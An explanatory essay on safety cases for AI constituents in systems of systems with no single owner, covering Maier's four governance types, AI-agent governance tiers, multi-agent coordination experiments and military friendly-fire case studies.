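# Safety assurance for AI in systems of systems with no single owner

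## Basic terms for systems of systems, safety cases and AI

A system of systems is made up of systems that can each work alone and that their owners run at least partly for their own purposes. Examples include road networks, power grids, shared airspace and military coalitions. Engineers call each part a constituent system. Sometimes an organisation, called the coordinating body, is responsible for the goals of the whole, though its power over the constituents varies widely. A growing number of constituents contain AI. For example, a driverless taxi shares the streets with buses, private cars and traffic signals that the taxi company does not own and cannot alter.

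A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators and customers often expect one when a product could hurt people. The method normally assumes that one organisation can see, specify, test and change the whole system, but in most systems of systems no organisation can do all of that.

### Maier's two tests

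Read literally, the phrase "system of systems" excludes almost nothing. Even a personal computer would qualify, since its disk drive and monitor are also systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed that a system of systems must pass two tests. Its parts must be operationally independent, meaning that if the whole were taken apart, each part would still do something useful for its own operator. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that in practice separate organisations acquire the parts and keep running them for their own purposes while they belong to the whole.

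An air defence network passes both tests for a system of systems. A communication network links its radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command centres, but different programme offices buy these parts, sometimes for different armed services, and separate units operate them. A battery that loses contact with the network can still fight, and the fallbacks Maier describes extend to a lone gunner with binoculars. A single missile fails both tests because its motor, body and sensor, however complicated, are useless apart and nobody operates them separately.

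A city's road traffic also passes this test. Maier discussed it as "intelligent transport", which was mostly a plan in 1998. People and firms buy the vehicles, public agencies at several levels run the signals, and travellers decide where to go and whether to share data about their trips. Cars still work when the signals are out, and the signals work regardless of which cars are on the road.

Earlier writers had defined systems of systems by size, complexity or geographic spread instead. Maier objects that these properties make little difference to how engineers should do the work. If one authority buys an air defence system and one command runs it, the system poses the same kind of problem on a single ship as it does across hundreds of square miles. Putting all the parts on one ship does not remove the difficulty that arises when they have independent owners and commanders. Distance affects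 the links between parts, for instance their delay and capacity, but does not determine who makes the decisions.

Some cases, such as the International Space Station, fall in between. National space agencies built its parts with a good deal of independence, but most of those parts could do little alone, and the station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component. NASA, the programme's integrating organisation, had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time. Maier warns more generally that builders who believe they have more control than they do tend to leave out the standards and incentives that would have kept the parts working together.

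The current international definition, as given in SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)* (an entry in an online handbook for systems engineers), emphasizes that the constituent systems together provide a capability that none has alone. For safety, their independence matters more, because it determines who can correct a problem. Independence also comes in degrees, and engineers distinguish directed, acknowledged, collaborative and virtual systems of systems, ordered from most to least central authority.

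### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions between constituents and that no constituent shows alone. It is often the reason for connecting them. For example, an air defence network can choose the best-placed battery for each target, which no battery can do by itself. But emergent behaviour can also be harmful, and it can be hard to predict even for someone who understands every constituent well.

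*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which examining agents one at a time would have revealed almost nothing about how their groups performed. Groups of nine AI agents shared resources that allowed eight jobs to finish. Each agent's instructions included a number. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others the numbers differed. The full set of instructions across the experiment was identical in both conditions, so only the grouping changed. Agents running on the model Sol asked for the option labelled A about equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 of 216 requests). Yet nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, and none of the groups with a common number did.

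*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a more serious example from a simple traffic game. Commuters choose between two identical roads. If *n* out of *N* commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. The researchers ran the game with 50 agents built on one GPT model. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many other drivers would see the same tip and might switch. About 96% of the agents then took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

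With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut that to 26.4 by switching alone, so the split was not an equilibrium. The crowding still lasted for the full 100 rounds, whereas twelve groups of human players stayed close to an even split. The game used two identical roads, so its figures are of little use for estimating journey times in a real city. The more general lesson is that the crowding occurred without anything breaking down, so a search for faulty parts would have found nothing.

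### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. A moving vehicle with failed brakes is a hazard; if it hits someone, that is an accident. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. These definitions broadly follow the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard the ministry applies to its contractors.

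Safety cases developed in response to disasters, among them the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). A safety case has three ingredients: claims about safety (assurance claims), evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose that a company runs a driverless shuttle between two buildings on its own fenced site. A much-shortened safety case might look like this:

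- Main claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying staff along the marked route at up to 15 km/h.
- Argument: the company has found the hazards and controls each one.
  - Claim 1: the list of hazards is complete enough to rely on. Evidence: an analysis by engineers and site staff.
  - Claim 2: the shuttle stops before it reaches a person on the route. Evidence: brake tests, and 1,000 trial encounters with dummies without a failure.
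  - Claim 3: the shuttle stops if a sensor fails. Evidence: tests in which engineers disconnected each sensor in turn.

The argument matters as much as the evidence. Brake tests don't support the main claim until someone explains why stopping in time, together with the other two claims, is enough to establish it. The stated setting matters too, because the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024, *The Safety of Autonomy*).

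### The powers behind the argument

The shuttle's safety case depends on four powers that the company takes for granted. The company can set the boundary, using the fence to limit which people and vehicles the hazard analysis has to cover. It can set requirements for the shuttle and everything near it, such as banning forklifts from the route if they block the sensors' view. It can approve changes, so nobody installs new braking software until the safety staff have looked at it. It can also order the shuttle to stop if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

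The Ministry of Defence writes similar powers into its contracts. A contractor must define the boundaries of what it supplies, the environment and any known systems that will interact with it. It must also allocate safety requirements to the parts. If the contract includes support, a safety committee must approve changes before anyone makes them. For services, the contractor must act immediately against risks to life where necessary, with the agreement of the "accountable person", who has the authority to make executive decisions about safety.

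For systems of systems, the ministry requires contractors to record what they assume about neighbouring systems and what others may assume about theirs. In a more formal version of this idea, engineers call such paired statements contracts. The ministry accepts that the scheme "will not be infallible". More importantly, the scheme still has a single customer, the ministry, which must agree to any changes that resolve a clash between two contractors' assumptions.

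When the shuttle leaves the gated site for a city street, the system's boundary keeps changing because vehicles and pedestrians come and go by the minute. The company can ask the city for a longer red light at a crossing but cannot require it. A bus operator may update its software, or a rival may double its fleet, and the company may find out afterwards. The company can halt its own shuttles, which might block the street for everyone else, but it cannot halt the rest of the traffic. A public authority may hold some of these powers over some of the constituents, but it rarely holds all four over all of them.

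### What an AI constituent adds

These difficulties would exist even if every constituent ran on conventional software, and automation alone does not make them much worse. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run trains without human control and has a good safety record. McDermid and colleagues connect this record with the railway's well-defined and fairly controlled environment, where barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains. Newer autonomous systems, however, work in open surroundings and have objectives that their designers can define only in part.

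Machine learning adds to this, because developers train the system on data instead of writing out its rules, so nobody produces a complete description of what it should do. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it may be impossible to trace a safety requirement to the part of a learned system that meets it, and asks contractors for an alternative argument. Specialists differ on how serious the problem is. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety methods still apply once engineers supplement them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, are more pessimistic about the AI itself. They argue that engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but that AI components are black boxes, so engineers should not trust them and the system should check them from outside as it runs. Both approaches need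 a designer who controls what surrounds the AI, and a taxi company, for example, has that control only over its own vehicles, not over other AI-driven vehicles on the road.

The evidence also changes when a component is learned. The shuttle completed 1,000 trial encounters without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The trials therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below roughly three in a thousand. That is a weak result for a vehicle that meets pedestrians all day, and it holds only for independent encounters that resemble the trials in light, weather, speed and other conditions. For a conventional brake circuit, engineers can also argue from the design that untested cases will behave like tested ones, but that argument is much weaker for a learned system. In the traffic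 game of Ezaki and colleagues, adding one sentence to a daily message was enough to undo the good result.

Finally, the AI may change. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that it increasingly comes from generic products, such as large language models, that were not built for the purpose at hand. The supplier can replace the model on its own schedule, and the constituent's owner may not hear about it. Owners of neighbouring constituents are even less likely to. Suppliers update conventional software too, but they can usually list what they changed and trace it to a requirement, whereas retraining can change behaviour that nobody thought to check. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated the game with Claude Haiku and Gemini models, the warning pushed the agents in the same direction but did not lock them onto one road. Switching on the original model's reasoning mode also prevented the lock. These changes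 helped, but a supplier that made the opposite change could jam the road even if no other owner's system changed.

Central powers can make a large difference. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. When users shared a computing budget, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the result for teams of every size. In a simulated clinic, giving every agent the same three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. But that remedy came from someone who could write instructions for all the agents, and a city street has no such person. What can anyone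 show about the safety of the whole when nobody has the power to set its boundary, fix its requirements, approve its changes or order it to stop?

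## Four kinds of authority over a system of systems

Directed, acknowledged, collaborative and virtual systems of systems differ in how much authority a central organisation has over the constituent systems. For example, a defence ministry may fund several constituents and command them in wartime, while a city may run the traffic signals but none of the cars.

Maier proposed the directed, collaborative and virtual types in 1998, but conceded that the evidence for these types was "much less clear" than the evidence for treating systems of systems as a separate class. Dahmann and Baldwin's 2008 conference briefing, *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems*, added the acknowledged type. The international standard *Systems and software engineering — Taxonomy of systems of systems* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019) now defines all four. The three standards bodies had finished voting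 on a second edition by June 2026.

### Who owns, funds and commands

In a **directed** system of systems, one organisation builds and manages the whole for specific purposes and controls the money. The constituents can still work alone, but in normal operation they serve the central purpose. Any separate offices that manage individual constituents answer to the central organisation. Maier's example is a regional air defence network.

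The standard describes an **acknowledged** system of systems as having "recognized objectives, a designated manager, and resources" of its own. The constituents keep their own owners, objectives, funding and development plans, so the manager of the whole cannot overrule the manager of a constituent. Dahmann and Baldwin introduced the type after studying 18 American defence programmes and organisations. Many of the arrangements they found had a central manager and budget, as directed ones do, but the constituents had kept their autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) describes such arrangements as "largely collaborative in practice", because constituents change only when their owners agree.

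In a **collaborative** system of systems, the owners work together "more or less voluntarily" towards agreed purposes. Each owner funds and commands its own system. A central body may exist, but it cannot compel anyone. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards for the Internet but cannot enforce them. Any enforcement comes from the large network operators, who can refuse to carry traffic from networks that break the rules.

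A **virtual** system of systems has no central management authority or centrally agreed purpose. Each owner funds and commands its own system for its own reasons, which may conflict with the other owners' reasons. The whole may still behave in an orderly way because of things like market success or the convenience of following a popular standard. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web as it was in 1998.

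Dahmann and Baldwin define the last two types slightly differently. For them, a collaborative arrangement has no objectives, management or funding at the level of the whole, and a virtual one is similar except that its constituents do not know about each other. The standard keeps Maier's version, which works better for safety because two drivers can see each other and still have no shared purpose or common manager.

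A system of systems can also change type. The Internet began as a directed system under the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, which wanted to share computers, and became collaborative as its users took it over for their own purposes.

### What an assurer can obtain

Suppose that an AI tool helps air defence operators by combining reports from several radars and warning of approaching aircraft. An engineer has to justify the claim that the tool gives its warnings in time. One of the radars belongs to somebody else, and the engineer (the assurer, for short) needs five things from its owner:

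- information, such as the radar's error rates and current software version
- a binding requirement that the radar puts an accurate time on every report
- a joint test of the radar with the tool
- a change to the radar if the test goes badly
- a way to stop the radar if it starts reporting aircraft that are not there.

The table below shows how much of this the assurer can expect under each type. Its entries are inferences from the definitions, and neither the standard nor the American guide lists them. A particular contract or law may give the assurer more.

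| Type | Information | Binding requirements | Joint tests | Changes | A stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | The central organisation can demand it | The central organisation sets them | The central organisation can order them | The central organisation can order and fund them | The central organisation can order it |
| Acknowledged | The owner supplies what it has agreed to supply | Only those the owner has accepted | By agreement, when both schedules allow | By negotiation, in competition with the owner's other work | The manager can stop using the constituent, but only the owner can shut it down |
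| Collaborative | Whatever members choose to share | Common standards, which a member can abandon | With members who volunteer | Only if the change suits the owner | Members can together refuse to connect |
| Virtual | Whatever is public or visible from outside | None, apart from the general law | None; the assurer can only watch live operation or simulate it | None; the assurer has to adapt its own system | The assurer can stop only its own system |

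In the directed case, the radar's managers and the tool's managers answer to the same organisation, so the assurer can get all five, at least in principle. Even here, cutting the radar off from the network does not necessarily stop it, because constituents of a directed system can work alone, and in air defence their designers want them to.

In an acknowledged arrangement, the radar might belong to another armed service, which bought it to watch the coast. The coordinating body's manager can ask for accurate times, but the Department of Defense found that such managers mostly influence owners and seldom direct them. The service may give the request a low priority or resist it. If it agrees, the fix will probably wait for the radar's next planned upgrade. Mismatched schedules also make joint testing difficult, and the department warns that testing the whole system of systems completely may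 be "infeasible or very difficult". It recommends using modelling and simulation to fill the gap, but adds that models are hard to validate in this setting.

Dahmann and Baldwin point out that the manager of an acknowledged system of systems may not know about every system that affects its objectives. An assurer may therefore not know which owners to ask for information such as error rates.

In a collaborative arrangement, the radar might belong to a neighbouring country that shares its data in return for other data. The assurer can rely on what the sharing rules cover for as long as both countries find the exchange worthwhile. This favours rules that are few and easy to follow. Maier gives the example of the MPEG video standards, whose developers standardised how equipment decompresses a video and deliberately left compression open. All equipment could then play the same files, and firms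 had a reason to join because they could still compete on compression. An assurer has a fair chance of getting the neighbouring country to put accurate times on its reports, but not of getting a veto over its software updates. If the radar goes wrong, the other members can refuse its data, which protects the tool from false reports but leaves a gap in its coverage.

In the virtual case, the tool might take aircraft positions from a public website run by hobbyists who don't know that an air force uses it. The assurer can record how often the data are late or wrong. But the assurer can't use that record to predict when the hobbyists will change the website, and no one has promised to warn the air force. The assurer can therefore only design the tool to cope when the data are wrong or the website is unavailable.

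### When builders misjudge the type

Maier's main argument for the scheme is that misjudging the type causes problems. Builders who mistake a collaborative arrangement for a directed one will rely on cooperation across organisational boundaries that, in Maier's words, "will not reliably occur in practice".

The International Space Station illustrates the problem. It was tightly connected and depended on one Russian component, although NASA did not have full control over its partners' contributions. With full control, the cheapest choice would have been a tightly connected station in which each major function exists once. Without it, the station needed duplicates of functions such as propulsion and life support, so that it could keep working without any one partner's part. A station with duplicates costs more to build, though Maier suggests that its robustness might save money during development.

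Maier's other example is a battle management system that several armed services share. Builders normally think of military command systems as directed, which is roughly right within one service, where standard operating procedures may be enough to make the parts work together. Across services, the same procedures may fail because central control over what people buy and how they operate it is much weaker. Vaneman (2013) supports this in *A Framework for Establishing System of Systems Governance*, a set of slides from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Vaneman writes that systems of systems within a single American service resemble the acknowledged type, while those that span several services resemble the collaborative type, and warns that the actual type often differs from what people believe.

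Maier's most important observation for safety may be that the designer of a directed system can require a constituent to act against its own interests, at least up to a point, while this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. Many safety measures require such action, since an owner loses something by slowing down, delaying an upgrade or switching off a system that is still earning money. A collaborative arrangement is therefore often least likely to supply the cooperation that a safety case most needs.

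The kind of authority affects what an assurer can claim. One claim might be "if the radar's clock drifts, its owner will disconnect it within a minute". In a directed system, a standing order and a record of drills could support this, but in a collaborative system the same written procedure shows only what the owner intended when it signed. A safer claim would be that the tool detects the drift and ignores the radar, which the tool's developer can test without anyone's permission. Ignoring the radar may also require another radar to cover the same area, which is the space station's choice between redundancy and control on a smaller scale.

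The opposite mistake, treating a directed system as a collaborative one, does less damage. The assurer will add fallbacks where an order would have been enough, but the safety claims will still be true. It is therefore safer to assume less authority when the type of system is in doubt.

Builders can also mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one. They then expect the overall system's purposes to stay fixed, when participants may add new ones at any time. Maier cites the Web, which its developers planned for exchanging scientific data and which people soon used for commerce, politics and crime. The setting that a safety case relies on can therefore change without anyone deciding to change it.

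### Objections to the four types

In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, the software engineer Sommerville accepts the general scheme but dislikes its names. "Virtual" now suggests something implemented in software, "collaborative" describes every system of systems to some extent, and "directed" implies an authority that Sommerville thinks no organisation really has, because management always involves negotiation. Dahmann and Baldwin partly agree on this last point, having found that directed cases are relatively rare and often not purely directed. Still, negotiation is different when a superior can settle the matter. If two departments of one company cannot agree on a safety fix, an executive can decide for them, whereas two independent companies can go on disagreeing indefinitely.

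Sommerville's more useful suggestion is to separate governance (setting goals, policies and constraints) from management (carrying them out). This leads to three types:

- In an organisational system of systems, both governance and management sit inside one organisation.
- In a federated system, the owners voluntarily join a governing body and agree that its decisions bind them.
- In a coalition, no formal governance exists, but managers cooperate informally, for instance by giving several months' notice before they alter an interface.

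The federated type describes a group with voluntary membership and binding rules, which the four-part scheme handles badly. Sommerville cautions that even in such a group, nobody can guarantee whether or when members will implement a decision. After the governing body votes for a software fix, an assurer still has to find out which members have installed it.

A more serious objection is that real cases mix the types. Dahmann and Baldwin note that one constituent may belong to several systems of systems of different types at once. This is also why defence officials can't simply turn acknowledged arrangements into directed ones. They can't put a satellite that serves five missions under the manager of one. Vaneman finds a mixture within a single programme, the US Army's Future Combat Systems. It planned its constituents centrally, but in an organisation whose habits suited the acknowledged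 type. Specialists also disagree about how to classify the Internet. Maier and the Department of Defense class it as collaborative, while Vaneman uses it as an example of a virtual system.

Even a single relationship can mix kinds of authority. Vaneman describes systems that span several services, where joint command ties operations closely together but technical direction and budgets remain loosely connected. A single label for the whole arrangement would misdescribe either the operations or the technical direction and budgets. An assurer of such systems might get a faulty radar switched off within minutes, then have to wait for another service's next budget to get it repaired.

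*Driving SoS Engineering* (Pratt, 2026) reviews about 140 classification schemes from several disciplines and finds none that covers everything an engineer of systems of systems needs to consider. It proposes five axes (complexity, context, capability, the focus of the system of systems, and the focus of its management) and keeps the four types as a label for governance, one of the many dimensions along those axes. That role seems about right, because the types describe who can make whom do what but indicate little about how complicated a system is or how clear its mission is.

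In a safety case, it is best to ask that question separately for each constituent and each power. The warning tool might have a directed relationship with its own service's radars, an acknowledged one with the coastal radar and a virtual one with the hobbyists' website. The argument then needs a different kind of evidence for each relationship, and different rows of the table may apply to different radars.

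### Governance tiers for AI agents

A newer scheme deals with AI agents, meaning programs in which a large language model plans and takes actions over several steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote it at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. They sort groups of interacting agents into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two of the agents have in common:

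- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs several agents that process claims in turn.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy their own agents under shared rules, which they have either agreed among themselves or accepted from a platform.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on public infrastructure with no central governing body. Agents treat each other with distrust by default, although participants may voluntarily adopt common standards.

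Singular governance resembles the directed type, since one organisation can obtain everything in the table. But many systems in this tier are not systems of systems, because their parts have no independent managers and so fail one of Maier's tests. Reid and colleagues also count an agent as singly governed when an outside vendor runs the underlying model, because they regard the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The vendor may still be able to change the model when it likes, so the organisation's power to obtain or prevent changes can be closer to what it would have in the acknowledged or collaborative type.

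Federated governance overlaps with the acknowledged and collaborative types but matches neither exactly. For example, an online marketplace can impose binding rules on every agent that trades there while having no objective for the whole system beyond keeping trade going. The agreement between members largely determines what an assurer can obtain. It can require members to take part in joint tests or disclose which models their agents use. Without such terms, each organisation sees only its own side. The shared infrastructure can enforce some rules, for example by rejecting messages in the wrong format. A stop also has limits that the table doesn't show. Once an agent has committed its owner to a transaction with another organisation, the owner cannot reverse it alone, and remedies through negotiation or the courts are slow.

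Open environments come closest to the virtual type. But when participants adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure to support them, the result resembles the Internet, which Maier called collaborative. Sommerville's types fit the three tiers better than the four types do, and his middle type has the same name as the middle tier. Coalitions and open environments match least well, because the members of a coalition know each other and give notice of changes, whereas an agent in an open environment may be dealing with a stranger.

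The four types describe the arrangement as a whole, whereas a tier depends on the weakest link between any two agents. If an insurer governs nine agents but has no agreement with the owner of a tenth, it is no longer working under singular governance. This cautious classification suits safety work because harm can start at a single ungoverned link.

Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can get their tier wrong for this reason. An organisation may build a service for human customers or suppliers and assume that it governs every agent involved. If a customer then uses an AI browser, or a supplier hands its side of the exchange to an agent, an independently governed agent has joined the system, and the failures typical of the federated or open tiers become possible. A customer or supplier can therefore bring an organisation into these tiers without its noticing, although Reid and colleagues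 write elsewhere that an organisation enters them by choosing to operate there.

In their consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other by design, and that those with customer-facing agents tightly restrict them. Consumers, however, can start using an agent without asking a risk department, and their agents are already beginning to use these services. An insurer that tested its claims assistant on conversations with people would then have evidence for a setting that no longer exists, even though it had not changed its software.

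## The defence record of directed and acknowledged programmes

Central authority over a system of systems is probably strongest in defence. A commander can order aircraft from several services to turn back, and a ministry can decide what equipment they carry. Even so, official inquiries describe two sets of accidents in which one part of an allied force fired on another, and auditors have found that large programmes to connect military systems often struggle.

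### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft were part of Operation Provide Comfort, in which a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. The fullest public review is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, re-examined the Air Force's investigation.

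On paper this was a directed system of systems. One task force ran the operation, and its air component issued flying rules that bound every crew. The air component had full operational control of the fighters and of the AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft. It had a weaker power, tactical control, over the Army's helicopters, which worked for a separate part of the task force that visited Kurdish villages. The accident happened in five steps:

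1. The Army's helicopters entered the zone before the fighters had searched it by radar, although no other aircraft was supposed to do so. The daily flying schedule gave no times for the helicopters, only the words "as required", because their plans were uncertain. The F-15 pilots did not know that they were there.
2. The Air Force crew of the AWACS did know. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown aircraft, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the helicopters. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the exchange.
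3. The F-15 pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio signal to another aircraft, whose transponder replies automatically with a code. The pilots said that they got no reliable reply.
4. Each pilot flew past once, for between two and four seconds. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks, which had fuel tanks mounted on their sides, for armed Iraqi helicopters. The other pilot had not identified them but did not say so.
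5. The pilots fired without consulting the officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. That officer had heard them on the radio but did not expect them to attack so quickly.

The Air Force's procedures relied on the assumption that any aircraft in an unsearched zone would not be friendly, but the Army's flights made it false. The AWACS crew had the information to correct the mistake, but the Air Force's investigators found that the organisations in the task force did not clearly understand their respective responsibilities.

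The failure of electronic identification shows the risk of accepting the first plausible explanation. The Army crews were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots did this routinely, and nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the code for the F-15s' failure to receive replies. GAO disagreed, because a later Air Force analysis showed that, with the settings the F-15 pilots described, some of their attempts should have produced a reply whatever code the helicopters used. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters at the time. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could establish why the F-15s received none, so correcting the code might have left the real fault in place.

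The power to stop the attack had also been weakening. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an AWACS order to break off an interception, and the air component's director of operations then told the pilots' representative that such orders were final. Even in this directed arrangement, the task force's commander had to negotiate for staff. The commander had asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on the staff to improve supervision of the fighter crews, but the Air Force command that would have had to supply one refused until after the accident.

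Starting the day after the accident, commanders put the helicopters' flight times on the schedule and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. They also required spoken confirmation, before each aircraft entered the zone, that its encrypted identification worked. Central authority made such repairs possible within days. Most needed no new invention, and the commanders could presumably have ordered them earlier if anyone had pointed out the gap.

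### Patriot and allied aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system made up of a radar, a computer and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, according to the US Army, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but hurt nobody.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the most detailed public account. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait along the published route. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

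As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification was based on the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew tried IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they took to be self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

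The crew had a missile symbol on the screen and an unanswered IFF signal. These two pieces of evidence were not independent, because the missing reply was one of the criteria the computer used to display the symbol. A single silent transponder therefore contributed to both. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not have used them without knowing that their IFF had failed.

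The battery also lacked other safeguards. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. It did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted their absence as a contributory factor, although the codes could have helped only if that part of the Tornado's transponder was still working despite the fault.

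Each owner had relied on the other. The RAF's crew expected that an aircraft on the published route would be safe from friendly missiles, but the people who wrote the route had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The Army's battery crew treated the lack of a transponder reply as a sign of an enemy, which was reasonable only if friendly transponders worked or the aircrews knew when they didn't.

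According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an article from the Pentagon's news service, US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder was faulty and that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules among eight contributory factors. The British conclusion is more useful for a safety case because it shows that the combined system can be dangerous even when every owner follows its own rules.

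The remedies available to the British depended on who owned each system. The RAF could recommend a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Patriot was American, so the British could only send their report to the American investigators and ask liaison officers to follow up.

### Why Patriot's operators trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, so the board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It also identified three shortfalls behind the accidents.

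The first was the encrypted form of IFF, which "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board could not understand why nobody had found support for a lasting fix. One possible reason is that a fix involves equipment on both aircraft and air defences, so no single owner can complete it.

The second was the lack of a shared air picture. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis air defence system lacked the necessary data links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, although people tended to assume that the systems exchanged data and agreed about what they were tracking. A Patriot battery could therefore be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was.

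The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to decide and most incoming objects are hostile. Conditions in 2003 were the reverse, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles.

Suppose that a classifier catches every enemy missile but wrongly flags one friendly flight in a thousand, a rate invented for illustration. Over the campaign it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so about four alarms in five would be false. But the same classifier would look excellent in a test that consisted mostly of missiles, and operators who had learned from such tests would have good reason to trust it.

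Training made the problem worse. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had practised recognising generic threats more than identifying false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". A person who must approve every launch is a weak safeguard if they have little practice in disagreeing with the computer and few other sources of information.

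The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. This would help only if the operators also had a better air picture, since more time to think is of limited use if they can see only the same misleading symbol.

Patriot's classifier used criteria that people had programmed, so investigators could examine them and identify which were too broad. If the classifier had learned from examples instead, investigators might have been able to show only that it misclassified descending aircraft, without finding a rule to correct.

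### Future Combat Systems: an attempt to direct everything

In both accidents, services had bought systems separately and connected them later. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme tried to avoid this by designing an entire brigade at once. When development began in 2003, the plan included 18 kinds of crewed vehicles, drones, ground robots, sensors and weapons, joined by a new wireless network. The Army hired Boeing, with the contractor SAIC, to integrate them.

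The programme's estimated cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006. In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, announced that the department would cancel the programme's vehicles, and that summer it ended the whole programme. By then the Army had spent more than $18 billion. Parts of the work continued in smaller programmes.

RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the programme for the Army in 2012. It advised the Army to establish early whether its ideas were technically feasible, and to avoid developing major new technology late in a programme. The Army had instead committed to a design whose parts depended on each other while many of the technologies were still immature. For example, the brigade's light vehicles were supposed to survive partly because the network would warn their crews of enemies in time, so a delay to the network also weakened the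 case for the vehicles.

The programme also did not direct everything it needed. Its network relied on new military radios that a separate programme was developing for several services. Giving one manager authority over a whole brigade therefore moved the boundary with other owners further out but did not remove it. This concentration of authority also meant that a single decision in 2009 could end the whole arrangement.

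### CJADC2: coordinating without control

The Pentagon is taking the acknowledged approach with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to let American forces and their allies share data across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. Analysts in many operations centres currently read data from several screens and type them into another system. The Pentagon set CJADC2's goals in 2019 and created a coordinating team in 2020. It asked Congress for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in the 2025 budget year.

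CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single purchase. The armed services still run their own projects, such as the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch, and operational commands are building their own data-sharing systems. The coordinating team can publish plans and recommend how to spend money. Its members come from the organisations it is trying to coordinate.

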